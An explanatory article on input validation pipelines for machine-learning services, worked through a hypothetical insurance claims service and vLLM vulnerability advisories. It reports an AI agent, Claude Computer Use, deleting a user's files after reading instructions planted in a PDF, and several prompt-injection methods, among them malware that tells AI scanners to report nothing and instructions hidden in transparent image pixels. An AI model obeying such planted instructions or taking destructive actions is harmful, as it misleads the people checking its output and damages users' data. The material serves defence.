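# Input Validation Pipelines for Machine-Learning Services

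## What input screening protects against, and the order of the checks

Input screening means checking data, and often converting it, before a machine-learning model acts on it. Ordinary software has long done something similar. OWASP's *Validate All Inputs*, a checklist from a software security non-profit, defines input validation as techniques for letting only properly formatted data into a program. An input validation pipeline is the ordered set of checks and conversions that a request passes through before the model acts on it. A machine-learning service has to check more than formatting, because a properly formatted image file can still make an image model give a wrong answer, and a grammatical sentence can still divert a language model from its task.

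In this hypothetical example, an insurance company lets customers send a photograph and a short text with each claim. The service receives 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 100 are attacks. An image classifier (a model that sorts pictures into categories) grades the damage in the photograph. A language model reads the customer's text and any writing visible in the photograph, then drafts a summary for the claims handler, the employee who decides whether to pay.

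### From upload to model

A driver sends an insurer a photograph of a dented door, two sentences of text and a form with a policy number. The server receives these as bytes, including perhaps 3 megabytes of compressed image and a few hundred characters of text. A decoder turns the compressed image into a grid of pixels. At 4,000 by 3,000 pixels, with three colour values for each, the grid holds 36 million numbers and takes up 36 megabytes of memory, twelve times the size of the compressed file.

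The classifier cannot use a grid of that size, so another program shrinks the picture to the fixed dimensions that the classifier accepts, say 224 by 224 pixels. That leaves 150,528 numbers, about 0.4% as many as in the picture that the claims handler would open on a screen. The program also rescales each number from the range 0–255 to the range 0–1. Software converts the characters of the text to a standard form and adds the text to the company's own instructions. The language model receives both as one run of text.

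### Hostile inputs

The oldest kind of attack on a machine-learning service targets the code that reads the input, not the model. Suppose the header of an image file understates the length of a block of data. A carelessly written decoder reserves memory for the stated length, copies in the whole block, and overwrites whatever lies beyond the reserved memory. This can crash the server or let the attacker run their own code on it. MITRE, an American non-profit that keeps a public list of software weaknesses, includes a file's actual size, as opposed to its stated size, among the properties that code may need to validate.

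An attacker can also overload a decoder that is working correctly. A decompression bomb is a small file that becomes very large when decoded. A single-colour picture of 50,000 by 50,000 pixels needs 7.5 gigabytes of memory when opened, but a PNG file can store it in less than 10 megabytes because PNG compression shrinks repetitive data about a thousandfold. The model has a similar weakness. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes as AI 100-2 E2025, describes energy-latency attacks, which tie up a neural network and require only the ability to send it queries.

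The classifier's judgement becomes the target when someone sends an adversarial example, an input altered, often slightly, so that a model gives a wrong output. A customer with a scratched bumper might adjust the pixels of the photograph until the classifier grades the bumper as destroyed, while the claims handler still sees a scratch. Researchers state how much alteration they have in mind as a perturbation limit, written ε: the largest change to an input that a stated threat model allows, under a chosen distance measure. (A threat model is a description of what the attacker wants, knows and can do.) Under one common measure, if x is the original list of pixel values and x′ the altered list, the limit requires

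|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every position i.

With ε = 8 on a 0 to 255 scale, an attacker can change every colour value by up to 8, which few people would notice. The attacker does not need a copy of the model. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent methods that use only a model's answers to trial inputs typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

Attackers outside the laboratory often use cruder methods. Vassilev and colleagues cite a case from Apruzzese and colleagues about a commercial detector of phishing pages (web pages that imitate a trusted site to steal passwords). Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 adversarial examples, which the attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring images, without any optimisation. A small ε describes none of these tricks, since cropping changes many pixels by a large amount. The count also leaves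 out every page that the detector passed with confidence, which is where a more refined attack would have ended up.

Prompt injection is text or image content that arrives as data but that a language model treats as an instruction. In the claims service, an attacker might add a sentence below an ordinary account of the accident, telling the model to report that an engineer has already confirmed a total loss. Two cases in the July 2026 edition of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems and defences against them, show how widely the results vary. In June 2025 Check Point Research described malware containing a message that told AI malware checkers to report that they had found nothing, but the message did not work on the models the researchers tried. In October 2024 the security company HiddenLayer put instructions in a PDF and got Claude Computer Use, an AI agent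 that operates a computer, to run a command deleting the user's files. Neither outcome predicts how a current model would respond, but the second shows that the possible harm depends heavily on what the model is allowed to do. If the claims model only drafts summaries, an injected instruction can mislead a claims handler, but if the model has authority to pay claims, the instruction could make it send the money. MITRE (2026) made prompt injection against organisations' chatbots one of the first scenarios in its project for rehearsing attacks on AI systems.

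Forged evidence is also a threat, even when it doesn't fool any model. A customer might edit a dent into a picture of an intact door, or send a photograph of somebody else's car. The classifier correctly grades the dent in the picture, but the customer's car has no such dent, so a more accurate classifier would not help. Identity checks give some idea of the scale that such fraud can reach. Vassilev and colleagues report that in the second half of 2020 the face-recognition service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool the checks that several US state agencies used for unemployment claims. The attempts used masks, deepfakes (AI-generated likenesses) and pictures of other people. The parallel is loose, because ID.me's system was designed to tell the right face from the wrong one, whereas the damage classifier was not designed to detect whether the damage is real.

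### Cheap, exact checks first

Vassilev and colleagues restrict their taxonomy to attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning and leave the rest to traditional cybersecurity. An engineer who worked from it alone would leave the image decoder unguarded. A pipeline for the claims service needs both kinds of protection, and a workable order is this:

1. Schema, shape and size. Before anything opens the photograph, a program compares the request with a schema, a machine-readable statement of the fields, types, shapes and ranges that an input may have. MDN's *Input validation*, a guide for web developers, likewise recommends allowing only the file types that a site needs and limiting the size of uploads.
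2. Decoding and conversion. An isolated decoder, with caps on memory and time, produces the pixels. Other software resizes the picture and puts the text into canonical form, the single standard representation that replaces all equivalent ones. (A computer can store "é" as one character or as an "e" followed by an accent; the canonical form settles which.)
3. Metadata. A program examines the data that accompany the picture, such as the date, the camera model and the name of any editing software. It also looks for a provenance manifest, a signed record, attached to a file, of where it came from and how it was edited. This layer needs the original file, because saving a picture afresh often discards such data.
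4. Known attacks and recent queries. The service compares the input with signatures, stored patterns (hashes, rules or embeddings) that identify known attacks. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and an embedding is a list of numbers placing similar inputs close together. Stateful detection adds a comparison with earlier queries, which can expose someone who is sending hundreds of slightly different versions of one photograph.
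5. Anomaly scoring. A statistical model gives the input an anomaly score, a number that says how unlike normal traffic it is.

Little published advice exists on the order of checks. Security Innovation (2013), a security company writing about web forms, recommends checking length, then characters, then format, then numerical range. Length comes first because it is simple to check and because limiting it protects the later checks. Some pattern-matching rules take extremely long to process a long, specially built string. This is a practitioner's rule unsupported by measurements, but the reasoning also applies to photographs.

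Saving processor time on the average request is a weak reason for the order of the checks, because nearly all requests come from honest customers and pass the early checks. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, 100 of them attacks, and its anomaly detector takes 20 milliseconds of processor time per request. The detector then uses about five and a half hours of processor time a day, and rejecting all 100 attacks before they reach it saves two seconds.

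The order of the checks matters because a single decompression bomb can take the server down if it reaches a decoder without limits, however rare such files are. Later checks also depend on earlier ones. An anomaly detector for images needs pixels, so the pipeline must decode the file safely before scoring it. Signature comparison must come after conversion to canonical form, because otherwise it would miss a copy of a known attack with one character stored differently.

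Exact checks are also more consistent and easier to explain. A 21-megabyte file always exceeds a 20-megabyte limit, and the service can tell the customer why it refused the file. The limit may still be a bad one if new phones take larger pictures. With an anomaly score, somebody must choose a threshold. Vassilev and colleagues observe that anomaly detectors used in security must miss very little while raising few false alarms, and that trying to do both leaves the models open to adversarial attack.

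### Four decisions

Each check can lead to one of four decisions. The pipeline can accept the input and pass it unchanged to the next layer or, after the last layer, to the model. It can convert the input to a standard or cleaned version and continue with that. It can reject the request, so that the model never receives it. Or it can hold the request while a slower program or a person checks the input further.

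The UK Department for Education's *Processing User Input (input validation and sanitisation)* advises developers to accept only input that looks exactly as expected and to refuse everything else, which works well for fields with an exact format, such as a policy number. GitHub (2022) similarly recommends rejecting input that breaks a rule, and ranks sanitisation (removing the bad parts of an input) as the least effective technique, though better than nothing. The conversion layer is still useful despite that ranking, because it decodes and resizes every photograph, malicious or not, and so does not depend on anyone having recognised the bad parts.

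The statistical layers provide weaker evidence, and refusing inputs outright because of it would turn away honest people with unusual photographs. Further checking is a better response to these inputs. The company behind the phishing detector sent security analysts the samples that its model marked as uncertain.

### Which layer catches what

In the table, "yes" means the layer can stop the attack if it is built correctly, "partly" means it catches some versions of the attack, and "no" means the attack contains nothing the layer can check.

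| Hostile input | Schema, shape and size | Decoding and conversion | Metadata | Known attacks and recent queries | Anomaly score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malformed data | Partly: wrong types, impossible headers | Yes: the decoder fails inside its isolated process | No | Partly: files already on record | No: the file has already been through the decoder |
| Exhaustion of memory or time | Partly: stated sizes above the limit | Yes: caps on memory and time end the job | No | Partly: repeated files, floods of requests | Partly: inputs built to slow the model |
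| Adversarial example | No: the file is well formed | Partly: resizing may weaken the alteration but raises no flag | No | Partly: copies, and runs of near-identical queries | Partly: an attacker can aim for a normal score |
| Prompt injection | Partly: text above the length limit | Partly: canonical form exposes some disguised characters | Partly: instructions in a caption field | Partly: known wordings | Partly: text unlike ordinary claims |
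| Forged evidence | No | No: resizing may even remove traces of editing | Partly: editing software, contradictory dates, a manifest | Partly: photographs from earlier claims | Partly: some traces of editing or generation |

The last three rows contain no "yes". Exact rules cannot catch a hostile input that is also a valid one. This happens outside machine learning too. GitHub gives an example of an e-mail address that internet standards permit and that can still carry an attack.

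The weak entries for adversarial examples reflect a long record of failed defences. Vassilev and colleagues describe a field in which researchers repeatedly published defences, tested them against fairly weak attacks, and then saw stronger attacks break them. Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. Tramèr and colleagues circumvented thirteen defences by designing an attack for each one. Later work found that detecting adversarial examples is as hard as building a model that withstands them, which removes the main attraction of a detector, that it might be easier to build.

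Vassilev and colleagues judge that three approaches have held up better, and all involve more than a filter in front of an unchanged model. Adversarial training generates adversarial examples during training and adds them to the training data with their correct labels. It takes a lot of computation and usually lowers accuracy somewhat on ordinary inputs. Randomised smoothing runs the classifier on copies of the input with random noise added and returns the most likely answer. For some inputs, but not all, this gives a proof that no alteration below a certain size, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes, can change the result. Formal verification proves such properties by analysing the network mathematically, but it scales poorly to large models. The closest to a pipeline layer is a variant of smoothing that puts a separately trained noise-removing model in front of a standard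 classifier. Its guarantee still covers only alterations of limited size, which excludes a cropped or forged photograph.

MITRE nevertheless lists both detection and conversion among its mitigations. The July 2026 edition of ATLAS calls them "Predictive AI Adversarial Input Detection" and "Predictive AI Input Restoration". The detection entry advises operators to find and block adversarial examples before the model runs, using statistical tests, auxiliary models, consistency checks or detectors made for one kind of data. It also advises them to watch for patterns across queries as well as oddities in a single input. The entry includes excessive computation among an attacker's possible aims, so it also covers part of the second row of the table. The restoration entry describes removing or disrupting the alteration with methods such as noise removal, compression, resampling and randomised transformations.

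Both entries have "Predictive AI" in their names, which limits them to systems like the damage classifier. The language model falls under a separate entry, "Generative AI Guardrails", which covers screening prompts for injection attempts and blocking, modifying or routing unwanted content. Those last three actions are close to three of the four decisions above. The nearest entry for forged photographs is "Deepfake Detection".

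MITRE tells operators to evaluate their restoration method against adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs with knowledge of the defence. Its detection entry contains no such instruction, but operators would do well to test detectors the same way, since Carlini and Wagner defeated all ten of the detectors they examined.

### Four rates

Neither entry gives the share of attacks that the operator of a claims service should expect to catch. To estimate it, the operator needs a test set of requests that people have labelled as attacks or harmless, and four counts: attacks flagged (true positives, TP), attacks missed (false negatives, FN), harmless requests flagged (false positives, FP) and harmless requests passed (true negatives, TN).

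- The detection rate is the share of attacks that a check flags: TP / (TP + FN).
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that a check flags: FP / (FP + TN).
- The base rate is the share of all inputs that are attacks: (TP + FN) / (TP + FN + FP + TN).
- Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are attacks: TP / (TP + FP).

People often confuse precision with the detection rate. A check that correctly flags just one request all day has 100% precision but may have missed every other attack.

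The detection rate is measured only on attacks and the false-positive rate only on harmless inputs, so neither changes merely because attacks become rarer, but precision falls. In the claims service, where 0.01% of inputs are attacks, even a low false-positive rate can produce more false alarms than there are attacks. A test set made up half of attacks is convenient for measuring the first two rates, but it gives a far higher precision than the same check would have on live traffic. The detection rate also holds only for the attacks in the test set. A check that flags 99% of last year's adversarial examples may flag almost none of those made by someone who has studied the check.

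## Checking schema, shape and size

The schema check is the first layer of the pipeline. It enforces only the rules that an engineer thought to write down, and even a written rule can fail. In several recent flaws in model servers, the developers had set a sensible limit, but the code measured the wrong quantity or ran the check too late.

### Writing the schema

A schema for the claims form might look like this:

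| Field | Type | Required | Permitted values |
|---|---|---|---|
| policy_number | Text | Yes | Two capital letters, then eight digits |
| incident_date | Date | Yes | Any date in the past two years, up to today |
| damage_type | Text | Yes | collision, weather, theft, vandalism or other |
| repair_estimate | Number | No | 0 to 200,000 |
| description | Text | Yes | 1 to 4,000 characters |
| photo | JPEG or PNG file | Yes | One file with one frame, at most 20 MB; each side at least 224 pixels; at most 50 million pixels in all |

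The program should also refuse any field that the table does not list. Code further along may use an extra field, but developers often leave this rule out because such fields look harmless. For example, vLLM, an open-source server for language models, accepts an optional field with settings for the template that turns a conversation into a prompt. According to OSV's *CVE-2025-62426* (2025), a public vulnerability record, vLLM used those settings before properly validating them, so a specially built request could stop the server from answering anyone (a denial of service). An insurance customer has no reason to choose template settings, so the claims schema has no field for them.

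A range check can miss the special value NaN ("not a number"). If the program rejects repair estimates below 0 or above 200,000, NaN gets through, because every such comparison with NaN is false. A program that accepts only estimates between 0 and 200,000 rejects NaN, although the two rules treat all ordinary numbers the same way. The standard for JSON, the usual format for such forms, does not allow NaN, but Python's standard JSON reader accepts it. Python also treats "true" as a kind of integer, so a careless type check accepts it as a repair estimate of 1.

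The photograph needs a second schema just before the classifier, where it has become a tensor, a grid of numbers with one or more axes. The classifier takes 32-bit floating-point numbers between 0 and 1, in the shape 1 × 224 × 224 × 3 (one picture, then height, width and colour). An attacker who can only upload JPEG and PNG files has little influence over these properties, so the second schema mostly catches the company's own mistakes. If a programmer rewrites the resizing code and forgets to divide by 255, the classifier receives values up to 255 and still returns a damage grade, probably a wrong one. A range check catches the error on the first ordinary photograph. The tensor schema also has to change with the model, so if next year's classifier takes 336 × 336 pictures, the company should release the new model and schema together.

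### Inferring a schema from data

An engineer can write a schema for six fields by hand in an afternoon. Google needed schemas for more than 700 machine-learning pipelines, and much of today's practice goes back to the system it built. *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Breck et al., 2019) reported that hundreds of product teams used the system to check several petabytes of data a day.

It mainly targeted accidental errors. *Putting Machine Learning into Production Systems*, Colyer's review of that paper, retells the paper's example of such a failure. Google retrained a model every day on the previous day's queries. A call to another program began to fail for some of the data, and returned the error code −1 where the model expected an actual value. The field held integers, so −1 looked valid. The −1s went into the next day's training data, the model learned from them, and its results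 got worse for the affected queries. A rule that the field must be zero or more would have caught the fault at once, if somebody on the model's side had known that the field could never be negative. They may well not have known, since a different team produced the data.

Google's system therefore generates the first version of the schema from statistics on a batch of data, such as which fields occur and which values they take. Engineers put the schema under version control and edit it. A separate program compares each new batch with the schema and alerts the engineer on duty if something doesn't fit. If a field called "event" arrives with a new value, the system suggests adding the value to the permitted list, and a person decides. Colyer reports that teams usually needed to make only a few edits. According to TensorFlow's guide to the open-source version, however, the inferred schema is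 "best-effort" and users are expected to review and modify it.

That review matters more when some of the data come from attackers. A week of traffic at the claims service includes 700 attacks. If a program sets the maximum photograph size to the largest it has seen, a single decompression bomb can determine the limit. Traffic is a good guide to which damage types customers report and how long their descriptions run, but the size limits should be based on the server's memory.

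The system also compares whole distributions, because a value can be permitted and still turn up far too often. For each value v of a field, let p(v) be its share of the training data and q(v) its share of the data that the live model receives. The distance between the two distributions is

d = max over v of |p(v) − q(v)|,

the largest change in the share of any single value. Google's engineers had more familiar measures available, such as Kullback–Leibler divergence, but product teams found those hard to interpret and did not know where to set the threshold. "Alert me if any value changes by more than 1 percentage point" is easy to understand, and every alert comes with the value that caused it. In the failure above, that value would have been −1. In the claims service, if weather damage rises from 20% of claims to 26%, then d is at least 0.06, and the likely explanation is a storm.

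This measure is nearly useless for detecting attacks in a service like this one. Even if all 100 attacks in a day had the same strange value in the same field, they would change d by only 0.0001, a hundredth of the 1-point threshold.

A third part of Google's system tests the training code, not the data. For example, the code might take the logarithm of a field that the schema describes only as an integer, and then fail when the integer is zero or negative. The system generates random inputs that satisfy the schema and runs the training code on them for a few steps. A few hundred such inputs are often enough to trigger the common errors, and 6% of these test runs found an error. Each failure means that either the code should handle more inputs or the schema should permit fewer. The same method works for a live service. A test can generate requests that the claims schema permits, including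 the smallest and largest permitted values and sizes, and any crash is a sign of a missing rule.

Most of the evidence that these checks help comes from Google's own experience. Colyer reports that product teams fixed most of the anomalies the system found over 30 days, which suggests that most alerts pointed to real problems. In *Automatic and Precise Data Validation for Machine Learning* (2023), Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues reported that their method averaged 2.1 times the precision of an earlier one in a case study at a large technology company. That ratio could mean a rise from 10% to 21%, which would leave engineers with mostly false alerts, or from 40% to 84%, which would leave them with few.

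Formal schema checks seem to be rare outside the large companies. In *MLmisFinder*, Ben Amor, Selvanayagam and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that searches source code for seven kinds of misuse of cloud machine-learning services, and ran it on 817 open-source projects. It flagged 789 of them (97%) for ignoring schema mismatches.

The program flags a project if it imports no known validation library, imports one but never uses it, or never compares the schema of its training data with that of its test data. A project that tests every incoming request with a few ordinary lines of code would still be flagged, so the 97% figure doesn't show how many machine-learning services leave their inputs unchecked. In 107 projects that people had examined by hand, the program found every case of this misuse that they had found, and 99% of its flags were correct under the researchers' definition. The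 researchers add that projects with simple or standard datasets may not need an explicit check. The study is decent evidence that open-source developers seldom compare schemas formally.

### Three places to limit size

A colour picture of 10,000 by 10,000 pixels contains 300 million colour values, three for each pixel. At one byte each, they take up 300 MB. Many programs then convert the values to 32-bit floating-point numbers, which take four bytes each, increasing the total to 1.2 GB. A program that keeps both copies needs 1.5 GB.

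If the picture is a single colour, a PNG file can hold it in about 300 kB. The driver's 3 MB photograph of a dented door is about ten times the file size of this bomb but needs less than an eighth of the memory. The service therefore needs limits on the encoded bytes, on the declared dimensions before decoding, and on the output while decoding.

**Encoded bytes.** The 20 MB upload limit stops someone from sending a 5 GB file, though not a 300 kB decompression bomb. The server has to enforce it while the bytes are arriving. vLLM's speech-to-text service had a documented limit of 25 MB for audio files, but according to OSV's *GHSA-v82g-2437-67m2* (2026), the code read the whole upload into memory before comparing its size with the limit. It refused oversized files only after they had taken up memory, and enough such requests could end the process. The advisory suggests checking the stated size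 first, where that is reliable, and then reading at most one byte more than the limit. If the extra byte arrives, the file is too big and the server can stop reading. A size limit on a proxy in front of the server also helps, but the operator has to know to set one.

**Declared dimensions.** A PNG file states its width and height within its first 24 bytes, so a program can read them without decompressing the image, multiply them and compare the result with the limit. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, a result above 4,294,967,295 wraps round and starts again from zero. A colour picture of 37,838 by 37,838 pixels needs 4,295,142,732 bytes (4.3 GB), but the program would calculate 175,436 (175 kB). Using 64-bit numbers or checking each side separately before multiplying avoids this error.

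The schema's 50-million-pixel limit accepts a full-size picture from a 48-megapixel phone, which takes about 146 MB when decoded, and rejects the 10,000 by 10,000 picture. It also rejects 200-megapixel pictures from phones. If one honest customer in a thousand sent such a picture, the limit would turn away 1,000 people a day, ten times the number of attacks. The company can avoid most of these rejections by having its app shrink large photographs before uploading them.

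**Output while decoding.** A file's header can misstate its decoded size, and some files have no single figure to check, since an animation may contain any number of frames. The decoder must therefore also count its output as it runs and stop at the limit. vLLM's speech-to-text service had no such limit. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3404* (2026), the advisory for CVE-2026-54233, describes a 25 MB audio file that passed the upload limit. Because speech can be compressed very heavily, the file held about 8.7 hours of it, which decoded to about 5.7 GB, 232 times the size of the file. The code collected the decoded pieces in memory and then joined them into a second, contiguous array, raising peak memory use to about 14.9 GB for one request. A handful of simultaneous requests could exhaust a large server's memory.

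vLLM did have a setting for the maximum length of a clip, 30 seconds by default, but the code applied it only after decoding the whole file. Thirty seconds is about a thousandth of 8.7 hours. If a service needs no more than 30 seconds of sound, its decoder can stop after about 5.5 MB of output. A limit on duration belongs inside the loop that does the decoding.

The service needs both the second and third limits. The second is needed because some decoders reserve memory for the entire picture as soon as they have read the header, before a counter of decoded pixels can start. Without the third, the service would rely on the picture size in the header, which the attacker wrote.

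A request can be too large even if each item in it is within its limit. If the insurer accepts ten photographs with each claim, ten pictures of 50 million pixels would pass every check in the table but together need 1.5 GB, so the schema would also have to limit the total number of pixels in a request. The server also needs enough memory to handle simultaneous requests. A million requests a day is about 12 a second on average, and more on the morning after a hailstorm. If eight decoders run at once and each may produce 150 MB, the server must have 1.2 GB free for them. If each decoder also converts the full-size picture to floating-point numbers before shrinking it, they need 6 GB. Shrinking the picture first reduces the floating-point copy to about 0.6 MB.

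The schema allows 4,000 characters of text, but the language model's work depends on the number of tokens, the word fragments into which software splits the text. Ordinary English averages around four characters to a token, while rare symbols can take several tokens each. A description of 4,000 rare symbols might therefore contain more than ten times as many tokens as 4,000 characters of English, so the service should check the length and then count the tokens. It should also limit the length of each summary and the number of summaries per request, because a very short request can produce a great deal of output. vLLM has a limit of this kind and, according to OSV, applies it before the request reaches the engine, the part of the server that runs the model.

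These limits do not protect against a bug in the decoder, such as vLLM's CVE-2026-22778, which a small and apparently ordinary file might trigger.

### Shapes, tiny pictures and forgotten routes

vLLM lets some callers send a picture as an embedding that they have computed themselves, instead of as an image file. An embedding for a given model has a fixed length. If that length is 4,096, then n embeddings form a tensor of shape n × 4,096. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2019* (2026), an advisory for CVE-2025-62372, explains that vLLM checked how many axes the tensor had and did not check how long each one was. A tensor of shape n × 1,024 also has two axes, so it passed, and the engine crashed when it tried to fit the numbers into a space of the wrong size. The flaw had been there since the developers added support for image embeddings in version 0.5.5, and they fixed it in 0.11.1.

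A schema should give the length of every axis. If a length can vary, the schema should name it and set a range, as in "n × 4,096, with n from 1 to 16". If the request also has a list of n captions, the check should confirm that n is the same in both places.

The flaw also affected models that do not accept embeddings. For those models, the software detected the invalid input only inside the engine, where the failed check brought down the server for everybody. A check has to run where a failure rejects only the request that caused it. Until they could install the fix, operators could avoid the flaw by setting the permitted number of pictures and other non-text inputs to zero, but this stopped models from reading pictures.

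CVE-2026-22773 is a good argument for setting minimum input sizes, though engineers tend to think of size limits as maximums. Programs store colour pictures as either (height, width, colour) or (colour, height, width), and some software guesses the order by looking for the axis of length 3. The guess is safe for a photograph of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels. OSV's *GHSA-grg2-63fw-f2qr* (2026) describes software that guessed wrong on a single-pixel picture, whose shape is 1 × 1 × 3. It therefore miscalculated how many patches (small tiles) it would cut the picture into, calculating 17 when the data contained 9. No code handled the resulting error, and the whole server stopped.

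The advisory recommends a minimum size and code that catches the error. A minimum of 2 pixels would be too low, because a picture 3 pixels high is ambiguous in the same way. The claims schema requires 224 pixels on each side for a different reason: the classifier would have to enlarge anything smaller, and a dent cannot be assessed from so small a picture. That rule would also have refused the one-pixel picture. Recording the order of the axes is still better than guessing it, because a minimum size only prevents the wrong guesses that somebody has already noticed. Of the flaws in this group, this one is the most relevant to the claims service, because customers cannot send it embeddings but can send it very small pictures, which its language model reads. Random tests generated from the schema would probably have found the problem if they included the smallest picture that the schema allowed.

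A size limit protects a service only if every input path enforces it. vLLM takes 32 frames from a video by default. According to *CVE-2026-34755* (2026) in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), the code for ordinary video files enforced that limit, but the code for video sent as a series of JPEG images encoded as text had no limit. A 640 by 480 colour frame takes 921,600 bytes once decoded, so 32 frames take 29 MB and 5,000 take 4.6 GB.

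NVD's *CVE-2026-5497* (2026) lists the same function and the same missing limit. The two records look like one flaw that entered the database twice, through GitHub and through the bug-reporting site huntr.dev. They give different first affected versions, 0.7.0 and 0.8.0, but OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2302* (2026) lists the second as fixed in 0.19.0, the same version that NVD gives for the first. Anyone who compares products by counting CVE numbers would count this flaw twice.

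Enforcing each limit at a point that every route must pass through fixes this kind of mistake. The claims service might receive photographs from its app, its website and a bulk upload that repair garages use, and a queue might resend failed requests. If a different programmer wrote each of these, the limits probably no longer match. The company can test for this by sending one oversized photograph through each route and checking that it is rejected every time.

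vLLM appears so often here partly because its developers publish detailed advisories, and that is a reason to learn from it more than a reason to avoid it. Other servers have similar problems and describe them more briefly. OSV's *CVE-2025-33201* (2025) records that very large requests could cause a denial of service in NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server in versions before 25.10, because the server did not properly check for unusual conditions. The entry is two sentences long, too short for an engineer to tell which limit was missing.

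### One check, three attempts

The developers of vLLM needed three attempts to secure their check on sparse tensors. A sparse tensor saves space by storing only the numbers that are not zero, each with its position. A list of a million numbers, all zero except for three, becomes three numbers and three positions. To turn it back into an ordinary list, a program reserves memory for a million numbers and writes each stored number at its position. If a position is 2,000,000 or −5, the program writes outside the memory it reserved. Every position must therefore be at least zero and less than the length of its axis. PyTorch, the library that vLLM uses for tensors, can check this but skips the check by default to save time.

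In November 2025, NVD's *CVE-2025-62164* reported that vLLM loaded tensors from users without sufficient validation. Users sent them through prompt embeddings, a feature that accepts a prompt as numbers instead of words. A malformed tensor could crash the server and might have let an attacker run code on it. NVD listed the flaw as patched in version 0.11.1.

The patch switched off prompt embeddings by default but did not add the missing check, so an operator who switched them back on had the same flaw as before. In January 2026 the project published a second advisory, OSV's *GHSA-mcmc-2m55-j8jj* (2026), which calls the first fix insufficient. Version 0.13.0 added the check on positions. The second advisory received its own CVE number, CVE-2026-56340, only in June 2026, when NVD described it as a continuation of the first. A company that relied on CVE numbers to decide when to update would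 have believed for more than five months that 0.11.1 had fixed the flaw.

In August 2026, NVD's *CVE-2026-73557* (2026) described a way round the check. To perform the check, vLLM turned on PyTorch's own validation, loaded the tensor, then restored the previous setting. That setting applies to the whole process, and vLLM can load several parts of a request at once, so when one part finished and restored the setting to "off", another could still be loading and would go unchecked. This version of the flaw affected releases from 0.20.2rc0 up to 0.26.0, and again only where an operator had enabled prompt embeddings. GitHub rated it medium severity, with a limited effect on availability and no access to data.

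The developers responded to the flaw at each stage, and a test that sent one bad tensor to a server with default settings would have passed after every fix. A better test turns on the optional feature and sends many good and bad tensors at the same time. The check is also safer as a function that examines one tensor's positions and returns an answer, without depending on a setting that other code can change.

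The claims service can avoid this problem because its customers don't need to send tensors. It accepts JPEG and PNG files and builds every tensor itself, so the image decoder is the first complicated program to handle an attacker's bytes.

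## Decoding, resizing and normalising an input safely

The checks in a pipeline must examine the same data that the model receives. This is easy to get wrong because the claims service converts every photograph several times before a model receives it. If a check examines one version and a model uses another, an attacker can put harmful content in the unchecked version.

It is safest to decode each file once and pass the resulting pixels to every later image check, both models and the claims handler's screen. Many services instead pass the original file to several programs, each of which decodes it separately.

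### One file, two readings

A parser is a program that works out the structure of a file or message. Two parsers can extract different content from the same bytes, often because the format's standard doesn't specify how to handle a case. Suppose an attacker sends a JSON claims form that contains the field repair_estimate twice, first as 400 and then as 4,000,000. Some JSON parsers keep the first value and others keep the last. If the schema check keeps the first and the payment software keeps the last, the check approves 400 but the payment software reads 4,000,000, twenty times the limit of 200,000. The service should refuse a form with a repeated field. It should also pass on the values the check has read, so that no later program parses the original text again.

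A picture can also hide content from a person that a program still reads. A PNG file can store a colour and a transparency value for each pixel. A web browser draws a fully transparent pixel in the colour of the page behind it, usually white, but a program that discards the transparency values keeps the hidden colour. An attacker could surround a photograph with a transparent border whose hidden colours spell out an instruction. The claims handler would see a white border, but the language model might receive the instruction. The decoder can prevent this by blending every picture onto a white background before anything else uses it.

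Different libraries also decode the same ordinary JPEG photograph to slightly different pixels, as *SysNoise* (2023) found for Pillow (also called PIL), OpenCV, FFmpeg and NVIDIA's DALI. Some use a faster, less exact version of the calculation that reverses JPEG compression. ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, lost 0.98 percentage points of accuracy on average when its images were decoded with a different library from the one used in training. At a million photographs a day, a loss of that size would mean nearly 10,000 more misclassifications, even without an attacker.

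Vision-language models, which process pictures and text, can be sensitive to a single row of pixels. *Reading Right, Answering Wrong* (2026) describes how a model's software chooses the number of tiles or tokens for a picture from its dimensions. Two pictures that differ by one pixel in height can therefore be divided into different numbers of tiles or tokens. A screening program that trims one row from the edge may test a different input from the one the model receives.

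Programs can also disagree about a file's type. The sender controls both the file's name and the type that the browser declares, so neither proves the file's type. The first bytes of the content are better evidence. A JPEG file starts with FF D8 FF, and a PNG file starts with a fixed sequence of eight bytes. A JPEG with a ".png" extension is usually an honest mistake, and a service that permits both formats can accept it and correct the label. If the content matches no permitted format, the service should refuse the file whatever its name.

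Checking a file's first few bytes is only a first test, because one file can be valid in two formats. Programs that open ZIP archives look for the index at the end of the file, while programs that open JPEGs start at the beginning. A JPEG with a ZIP archive appended therefore opens as a photograph in one program and as an archive in the other. Decoding the image completely and passing on only the pixels discards the archive.

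### Decoding

NVD's *CVE-2026-22778 Detail*, published in February 2026, describes two flaws that together let an attacker run code on a vLLM server. When somebody sent vLLM an invalid image, the server returned Pillow's error message, which included an address in the server's memory. Operating systems place a program's data at unpredictable addresses so that an attacker who finds a memory bug won't know which address to target. The leaked address reduced the number of possibilities from 4 billion to about 8. If each wrong guess crashed the server for ten seconds, trying all 8 would take 80 seconds, compared with more than 1,200 years for 4 billion.

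The second flaw was in a decoder for JPEG 2000, a different format from ordinary JPEG. A malformed file could make the decoder write past the end of the memory reserved for it. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-565* (2026) rates the two flaws together 9.8 out of 10 for severity. According to OSV, a default vLLM installation required no credentials, but only servers running a video model were affected. The flaws were introduced in version 0.8.3 and fixed in 0.14.1.

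Four precautions would have helped, and the claims service needs all of them.

The first is a short list of permitted formats. General-purpose image libraries usually choose a decoder based on a file's content, so a JPEG 2000 file named "photo.jpg" can reach a decoder that the company never meant to use. The claims service should either leave out every decoder except those for JPEG and PNG or restrict the library to those two. (Pillow's function for opening images accepts such a list.) The list for video needs more detail, because a video file is a container whose frames can be in any of dozens of formats. A short list also rejects some customers' photographs. iPhones save photographs as HEIC by default, and it is better to convert these in the company's app than to run a third decoder on the server.

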